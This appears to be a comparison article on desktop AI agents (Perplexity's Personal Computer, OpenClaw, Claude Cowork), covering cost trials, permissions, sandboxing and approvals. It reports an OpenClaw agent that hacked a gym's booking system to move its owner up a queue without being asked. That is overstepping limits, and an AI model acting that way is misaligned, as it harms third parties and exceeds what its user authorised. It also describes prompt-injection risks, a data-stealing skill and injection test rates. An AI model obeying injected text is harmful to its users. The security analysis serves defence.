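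Vargas estimates that Max has to save five to ten hours a month to pay for itself, which implies that an hour is worth $20 to $40. The estimate leaves out the time spent checking an 18-page report. Someone who plans to send the report to a client should open the sources for at least the prices and any surprising claims, which could easily take an hour.

Wyndo is the most selective of the four, using Perplexity's agent only for jobs that run on a schedule, draw on several apps or benefit from more than one model. Wyndo kept Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for drafts, files and analysis, and would skip Perplexity's agent for a task that doesn't repeat, needs only one source or doesn't help with a decision.

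These reviews have a serious gap for someone considering a Mac mini, because they don't measure how well the agent works with local files and Mac apps. Karo's scorecard has no row for those features. Vargas describes them, but the timed tests were all of cloud work. The agent gets its best marks for research, which it can do in the cloud without access to a Mac. So the reviews support paying for Perplexity Computer for some jobs, but give little reason to think the Mac makes it more valuable.

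To supply the missing evidence, people outside Perplexity would need to give the agent ordinary jobs on a Mac, such as filing invoices or replying to messages, and record how often it finished correctly, how long the owner spent supervising it, and what it damaged. Their records would need to include the weeks when a login expired or the Mac fell asleep.

### A trial with ten tasks

Someone considering Personal Computer can collect a little of this evidence in a month, on a Mac they already have. Pro's 4,000 bonus credits should be enough for most small tasks, and a monthly plan limits the loss to $20 if the agent isn't useful.

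1. Choose ten tasks that come up every week or two. Choose them before seeing what the agent is good at, and include at least five that need files or apps on the Mac.
2. Do each task once by hand and once with the agent, using a fresh example each time. Let the agent go first on half of them, because people tend to get faster the second time.
3. Start a new thread for each task, and leave the effort setting the same throughout.
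4. Time every minute spent on the agent's version: writing the request, answering its questions, reading approval prompts, checking the result and correcting it. Waiting doesn't count if the user was doing something else.
5. If the agent fails, count the time spent on it and then the time needed to do the job by hand.
6. Note the credits each task used. Keep a separate record of the setup time, which shouldn't recur.
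7. For another month, write down any mistakes that come to light later, and add the time it took to put them right.

Suppose a caterer finds that her ten tasks take 240 minutes a week by hand. With the agent, they take 150 minutes of her time, and she spends nearly half of that checking and correcting its work. She saves 90 minutes a week, or 6.5 hours a month, which is worth $195 if she values her time at $30 an hour.

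On the Pro plan, she pays $20 for the subscription and $30 for 3,000 credits. A basic Mac mini adds about $25 a month if it lasts three years, and electricity adds $1.50. She is roughly $118 ahead each month. She would lose about $31 a month on Max with the same results.

Ten tasks are too few to measure reliability well. If the agent gets eight right, its true success rate on similar work could be anywhere from about half to about 95%. The individual times are still informative. If she saves 80 of the 90 minutes on three tasks, she can use the agent for those three and do the other seven herself, so she buys fewer credits and has much less to check. If none of the three needs the Mac to be on while she is away from it, she doesn't need the Mac mini either.

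## Choosing between Personal Computer, OpenClaw and Claude's desktop agents

Personal Computer has two close rivals on the Mac. OpenClaw is free software that users install, configure and repair themselves. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, comes with a paid Claude subscription. Both changed a lot in 2026, and comparisons from the spring are now wrong about where Cowork runs its tasks.

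### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project. He dropped an early name, Clawdbot, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January. He joined OpenAI in February, and a non-profit foundation took over the project in July. He still makes the technical decisions, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation.

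OpenClaw's main part is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. It holds the owner's credentials and messaging accounts, and passes requests between the owner, the model and the tools. The owner usually gives it jobs through a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that watches a mailbox for security notices and sends a Telegram message when one mentions a product the owner uses.

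OpenClaw doesn't include a model, so the owner connects one, such as Claude, a GPT model, DeepSeek or a local model. Since version 2.0, released on August 30, the installer has searched the machine for AI access the owner already has, such as a ChatGPT login or a local model. It checks that the chosen model can answer a request before saving the choice. OpenClaw can also run some models inside their makers' harnesses, such as Claude in the harness behind Claude Code.

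By default, the OpenClaw agent can do almost anything its owner can. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that sandboxing is off and that commands run directly on the Gateway's machine without prompts. macOS still protects some folders and apps, but the owner soon has to lift that protection for useful jobs. To connect OpenClaw to Messages, a reviewer for Cisco (2026) had to give the Mac's command-line app Full Disk Access and permission to control Messages. The reviewer compared this to handing over a master key.

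The network defaults are stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the Gateway on an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and most messaging channels send unknown senders a pairing code instead of passing their messages to the agent.

Owners can restrict the agent further, but some of the settings are easy to misread. For example, if an owner blocks the tool for writing files but still lets the agent run commands, the agent can use those commands to change or delete files.

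### OpenClaw's security record

The first widely reported flaw in OpenClaw came in January 2026. The software would connect to a Gateway address in a web link without asking the user, so a malicious link could connect it to an attacker's server. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that version 2026.1.29 fixed this. That month, Cisco security researchers also tested a skill that a user had shared and found that it secretly sent data out.

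In March, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies and banks. Public trackers recorded nine new security entries for the software between March 18 and 21, and more than 100 advisories in the five months after it became popular, according to *ASTELD* (2026).

The same paper cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could contact. Over 15,000 of them, or about 3%, had known flaws that could let an attacker run commands. OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, but its container images, ready-made packages that many people use to run it on servers, are open to the network by default. Other owners probably changed the setting so that they could reach their agent from elsewhere. Version 2.0 stops a network installation that has no authentication.

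An incident in August involved no attacker. An Australian man asked OpenClaw to book him a place in a morning class at his gym. According to TechSpot, the agent discovered that a flaw in the gym's software allowed reservations months further ahead than the rules permitted, and then hacked the system to move him up the queue, which he hadn't asked it to do. A sandbox on his machine wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the agent did the damage through a website. Personal Computer and Cowork also take objectives and choose their own steps, so a request to either should state the limits on what the agent may do.

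OpenClaw has many security advisories partly because many people examine its code. Outsiders can't inspect Perplexity's code in the same way, so a shorter list of known flaws in Personal Computer is weak evidence that it is safer.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) concludes that OpenClaw's security problems are repeated failures to separate what the agent should trust from what it shouldn't, rather than isolated bugs. This is a more serious criticism than the number of flaws because, if it's right, fixing one bug at a time won't be enough. The study searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, found 162 about security, and combined them with security reports from the project's GitHub page. People post when something goes wrong, so the study can't show how often things go wrong.

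OpenClaw's developers usually don't treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. This is reasonable, because attackers can mislead any current model and the protection has to come from somewhere else. But by default, OpenClaw has no sandbox and runs commands without the owner's approval, so there is little else to stop an injection.

Version 2.0 added ways to keep passwords out of the chat and the model's context, restrict the agent to one folder, and cancel an approval if an automation changes, but it left sandboxing off by default.

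OpenClaw is less fashionable than it was. TechSpot reports that complaints in the months before 2.0 were mostly about stability, including a Gateway that wouldn't start after an update. The foundation counts 4.5 million new "claws" a week, but this is presumably the number of installations, not of continuing users. Development is continuing, and an October release, *v2026.10.1*, added full backups.

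### Claude Cowork, desktop control and Dispatch

Cowork reads and edits files, searches the web, runs code and uses connectors. According to Anthropic, Claude plans each task, divides complicated work into subtasks and may work on several of them at once. Perplexity's orchestrator works similarly, but Cowork uses only Claude models.

Until the summer, Cowork ran largely on the user's computer, although Claude itself was always remote. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent's main loop ran directly on the machine and its code ran in a virtual machine there. In July, Anthropic began running Cowork tasks on its own servers by default. Since October 6, all new tasks on the individual plans have run on those servers, but tasks that users had already started on their computers can stay there.

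A Cowork task now reaches local files through the Claude Desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that anything a task opens goes to Anthropic's servers. In May, Engadget distinguished Personal Computer from similar tools by its heavy use of the cloud. Cowork has since come to use the cloud in much the same way, while Perplexity has added a way to keep the entire task on the Mac.

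Anthropic introduced desktop control on March 23 in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026). If Claude has no better tool for a step, it can point, click and type in the user's apps. It asks before using each app, and some apps are off limits by default. But there is no sandbox between Claude and the screen, and the folder limits don't apply. If a user connects only an Invoices folder but lets Claude operate Finder, Claude can reach everything else through Finder. Claude can also end up in an app the user hasn't approved if a link in an approved app opens it.

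Dispatch lets the user message Claude from a phone and have it work on the desktop computer with local files and apps. The Mac has to be awake with Claude Desktop open. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* describes Dispatch as a limited beta on some individual plans, though Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) also found it on a Team plan in September. If a task needs permission, Dispatch forwards the request to the user. If the user doesn't answer within ten minutes, the software refuses the request and the task continues without that step.

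How often Cowork itself asks depends on the mode:

- In "Manually approve", the user decides.
- In "Automatically approve", Claude checks each action for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe, and then tries another way or asks the user. It skips this check for most connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow".
- In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions.

In every mode, Cowork asks before permanently deleting a file, but this protection doesn't cover desktop control. Manual mode is the right one for tasks that send messages or spend money. Anthropic holds users responsible for whatever Claude does on their behalf, including in scheduled tasks that run while the user is asleep.

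Harmonic Security, which sells help with securing Cowork, reports that in Anthropic's prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards. With them, the rate was zero for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5. Chen and colleagues found a much higher rate for Sonnet 5, 31%, but their attackers could rewrite an injection up to 64 times, and they were testing the models' resistance to attacks rather than Anthropic's whole product. Anthropic warns that the risk is not zero.

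### The three side by side

The table describes what an individual customer gets in late 2026. Personal Computer's entries summarise the normal cloud arrangement unless they mention local mode.

| | Personal Computer | OpenClaw | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Remote servers, or the Mac in local mode | Remote servers or the owner's machine | Anthropic's servers |
| Choice of models | Several companies' models; two models in local mode | Almost any, including local models | Claude only |
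| Files and apps | Folders and apps the user allows, connectors, Comet | Whatever the owner's account and macOS permissions allow | Connected folders, connectors, a browser, and apps the user approves |
| Isolation | Cloud sandbox for code, but not for actions on the Mac | None until the owner turns on a sandbox | Cloud sandbox for code, but not for desktop control |
| Approvals | Before sending, posting, buying or deleting | None before commands by default; strict approvals are available | Depends on the mode, with a separate prompt for permanent deletion |
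| Logs | Activity history | Transcripts, and a 30-day record of actions | Session history and past scheduled runs |
| Work while the user is away | Yes, but the Mac must be awake for local steps | Yes, while the Gateway's machine is on | Yes, but the Mac must be awake for local steps |
| Setup | Install the app, grant permissions, add connectors | Install, connect a model and accounts, then secure and maintain it | Install the app, connect folders and services |
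| Price | From $20 a month, plus credits | Free, but the owner pays for the model and the machine | Part of any paid Claude plan |

These agents' logs differ in what they record. OpenClaw's 30-day record lists who did what and whether it worked, but never message contents or file names. To find out which spreadsheet the agent changed, an owner has to check the transcript. Pogorelec notes that OpenClaw's incognito mode skips the normal transcript, so it is a poor choice for unsupervised work. Harmonic reports that Enterprise administrators have been able to retrieve full Cowork transcripts since August 26, although Anthropic's separate audit log still contains no Cowork events.

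The products also differ in how many companies see the user's data. If Cowork reads a contract, or OpenClaw reads it using Claude, the contract goes to Anthropic. Personal Computer normally sends it to Perplexity, which may pass parts of it to models from several other companies. Only a local model avoids this, so files that must stay on the machine need either OpenClaw with a local model or Personal Computer's local mode.

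### A weekly report from each agent

Suppose the manager of a garden centre sends its owner a report every Monday at eight. She takes last week's sales from a spreadsheet on her Mac, late deliveries from her email, and the weather forecast from the web. She wants an agent to start the report at six.

With Personal Computer, she chooses the folder, connects Gmail and schedules the task. The cloud can read the suppliers' emails and the forecast without the Mac, but the Mac has to be awake at six to supply the spreadsheet. The agent should then stop before emailing the report, so she has to read it and press send at about half past seven. At Perplexity's typical 350 to 950 credits for a multi-step report, running the task four or five Mondays a month would cost roughly $14 to $48 in credits.

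The result with Cowork would be much the same. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, from July, says scheduled tasks will run with none of the user's devices online, and gives the example of client preparation at 6 a.m. on Monday. That works for the email and the forecast, but not for a spreadsheet that exists only on a sleeping Mac. She could avoid the problem by keeping the spreadsheet in an online service that Claude can reach through a connector. Anthropic advises against scheduled tasks that send messages or open sensitive files, so she should have Claude prepare a draft, then send it herself.

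She might instead start the job through Dispatch, from her phone on the way to work. If Claude needs permission to run a command on the sales figures and she can't respond within ten minutes because she is driving, it will carry on without that step. She should check that the report has all its figures before forwarding it.

With OpenClaw, most of her work comes before the first Monday. She has to connect a model and her email and decide which folder the agent may use, and ideally she also sets up a sandbox. After that, a Mac mini could read the spreadsheet, write the report and email it to the owner at six without her. If she requires approval for commands, the agent may get stuck, because OpenClaw refuses a command by default when it can't reach anyone to approve it.

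The unattended version is the most convenient on a normal Monday. But the job includes reading email from outside the company, which could contain a prompt injection. With Personal Computer or Cowork in manual mode, she has a chance to notice that the owner's address has changed or an extra file is attached. With OpenClaw's defaults, she might not find out until the owner calls. Having OpenClaw send her the draft on Telegram would restore that check and take her a minute each week.

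For this report, Cowork is the easiest choice if she already pays for Claude. Personal Computer might research more thoroughly by using several models, but a weather forecast and a list of late deliveries don't need that.

### Srinivas's malware comparison

In February, Srinivas objected to OpenClaw's broad access to its owner's machine. He told Goldman that Perplexity Computer, by contrast, would feel more like assigning work to a colleague on Slack than watching an AI take over the screen. Two weeks later, Perplexity introduced Personal Computer, which can take over the screen if the user gives it the Accessibility permission.

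Personal Computer keeps part of the February design by running the agent's code in Perplexity's cloud, where a faulty program can't wipe the Mac. Perplexity also promised that users would approve sensitive actions, which OpenClaw doesn't require by default. Users don't have to run and secure their own server, and Perplexity can fix a flaw in its cloud for everyone at once, whereas OpenClaw users have to install each update themselves.

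Someone who grants Full Disk Access and Accessibility gives Personal Computer most of the access that Srinivas had called dangerous in OpenClaw, which was his main objection to it. A stranger's email can still mislead the model, and actions on the Mac still happen outside the cloud sandbox. In the normal mode, the files the agent reads also go to Perplexity, which isn't true of OpenClaw with a local model.

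"Malware" was also the wrong word, because malware works against the machine's owner, while OpenClaw's users install it deliberately, can read its code and can remove it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, similarly compared it to a virus that month, but Microsoft has since built Scout, an always-on agent for businesses, on OpenClaw's code. Both companies seem to have concluded that people wanted this kind of access and that they could make money by making it safer.

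The criticism still applies to OpenClaw's defaults. A new OpenClaw installation in December 2026 runs commands without asking and without a sandbox, much as it did in February. Personal Computer's defaults are different, but careful OpenClaw owners can tighten their settings, and careless Personal Computer users can grant everything the app requests.

OpenClaw's defenders answer by pointing to its openness and the control it gives owners. The foundation's slogan is "Your agent, your machine, your rules." Anyone can inspect the code, and its licence lets others continue developing it if the foundation changes direction. Owners can also switch models without changing agents. A Perplexity subscriber has much less recourse if the company drops a feature or raises the price of credits, as Comet's users found in September.

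OpenClaw's safeguards also support the argument about control. In read-only mode, OpenClaw never gives the model tools for editing files and refuses all commands, so a malicious email can't make the agent use them. When an owner approves a command, the approval covers only that exact command, folder and file. If the file changes before the command runs, OpenClaw refuses to run it. It doesn't offer approval at all for some commands that it can't identify this precisely. Few users will read the code behind these safeguards, but independent programmers can, and they can't read the code behind Perplexity's approval prompts.

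These arguments are strongest for people who use the controls. Most people keep the defaults, and an optional limit does not protect them if they never set it. The foundation says its agent "answers to you and you alone", but this is only partly true with a cloud model, because the model's provider receives every message. The project also depends partly on OpenAI, which is a major donor and hosts a team, led by Steinberger, that works on OpenClaw. However, the open licence would let others continue the project without OpenAI.

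A researcher told Fortune (2026) in February that more access makes these agents "more fun and interesting" but "also the more dangerous." This is a fairer description of the problem than the malware comparison, and it applies equally to an agent with a polished Mac app.

### Perplexity's bet on other companies' models

Perplexity's strategy is to combine the best models from several companies, including some that sell their own agents. Its main evidence that customers want this is that business queries spread across more models during 2025. The Next Web, citing VentureBeat, describes the figures as showing where queries were "routed". If Perplexity's software chose the models, the figures show how its routing changed, not necessarily what customers preferred. The figures are also broken down by model rather than by supplier. No model had more than a quarter of the usage by December, but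 two versions of Claude and two of GPT could produce that result with only two suppliers.

Srinivas gave Goldman a better figure when he said that more than half of Perplexity's business users select multiple models in a single workday. This suggests that many customers want a choice of models, although people who want one model for everything have less reason to use Perplexity in the first place.

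Another argument for the bet is that the leading model changes quickly. Perplexity replaced Claude with GPT-5.5 as the default orchestrator in May, ten weeks after launch. A Cowork customer has to wait for Anthropic to catch up whenever another company's model is better at the job. Srinivas told Goldman that he wasn't worried about model makers limiting access. He said Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations, and that Perplexity would adapt if access did change.

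Suppliers can also hurt Perplexity without cutting it off. Perplexity has to pay for the frontier models it uses and earn a profit on top, while Anthropic can include its own model in a subscription that also covers Cowork. Anthropic can also see what works and copy it. Sacra's *Cloud-native Agents Beat Local VMs* argued that people were moving from hobbyist setups to convenient paid products, and that Perplexity was ahead because its agent ran in the cloud while Cowork ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The first claim has held up well, but the second was only true until July.

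Another objection is that model makers increasingly train and test models inside their own harnesses, and OpenClaw's documentation cites an analysis that found models perform worse outside them. OpenClaw addresses this by running the maker's harness as a plug-in. If the effect is large, Claude in Cowork could outperform the same Claude model in Perplexity's harness, and Perplexity would have to make up the difference by choosing better models for the other subtasks. Perplexity's published usage figures aren't enough to tell which product performs better. A fair test would give both products the same jobs, including jobs with local files.

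Combining models helps Perplexity most while different models are clearly better at different things. If one model became the best at nearly everything, most customers could go straight to its maker. If all the leading models became equally good, combining them would no longer improve the results, although Perplexity could still bargain for a lower price. The openly available Qwen models that Perplexity adapts for local use give it some protection, because no supplier can take back a model that is already on the user's Mac.

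The Next Web puts Perplexity's annualised revenue at about $148 million in mid-2025 and its internal target for the end of 2026 at $656 million, more than four times as much. (The article gives the required growth as about 230%, which would fit a starting point nearer $200 million.) Perplexity was counting on Personal Computer and its business version to close the gap. A company under that much pressure may change its prices or plans, so customers considering an annual subscription have some reason to take this into account.

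### OpenAI, Google and Apple

OpenAI sells ChatGPT Work, which TechSpot lists with Cowork and Scout among the products that adopted OpenClaw's ideas. OpenAI therefore competes with Perplexity, but it also supplies Perplexity with models and helps fund OpenClaw. It makes sense for ChatGPT subscribers to try ChatGPT Work before paying for another agent.

Google put an agent into its Chrome browser in January 2026. It works on web pages, so it competes more with Comet than with the Mac app.

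In May, Apple's long-promised version of Siri with generative AI was still delayed, and Engadget thought Perplexity was trying to get ahead of it. Apple has since advertised the Mac mini as a machine for other companies' agents. Siri comes with the Mac, so it is worth checking what it can do in macOS 27 before buying anything.

### Which one suits whom

Personal Computer suits someone who does a lot of research, wants to combine it with files on a Mac, and would rather answer approval prompts than write security settings. A consultant who compares suppliers in six countries every month is a better match than someone who mainly wants tidy folders. It also suits people who need an agent that works entirely on the Mac but don't want to assemble one, provided their Mac has enough memory for local mode. It doesn't suit people who need a fixed monthly cost.

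Cowork suits people who already pay for Claude and mostly work with documents, spreadsheets and email. They can try it without a second subscription and don't need to buy credits for ordinary use within their plan's limits. It is a poor choice for files that mustn't leave the computer. It may also be unsuitable for American clinics' health records, because Harmonic warns that the agreement Anthropic signs for handling such records excludes Cowork.

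OpenClaw suits people who are comfortable with a command line, have a spare machine, and want to choose the model and inspect what the agent does. It is especially suited to a narrow job that runs often, such as watching a mailbox, because the owner can give it very little access and doesn't pay a subscription for the agent. One of its maintainers warned early on that people who can't use a command line shouldn't run it. The new installer lets people start without one, but someone who understands the sandbox still has to set it up.
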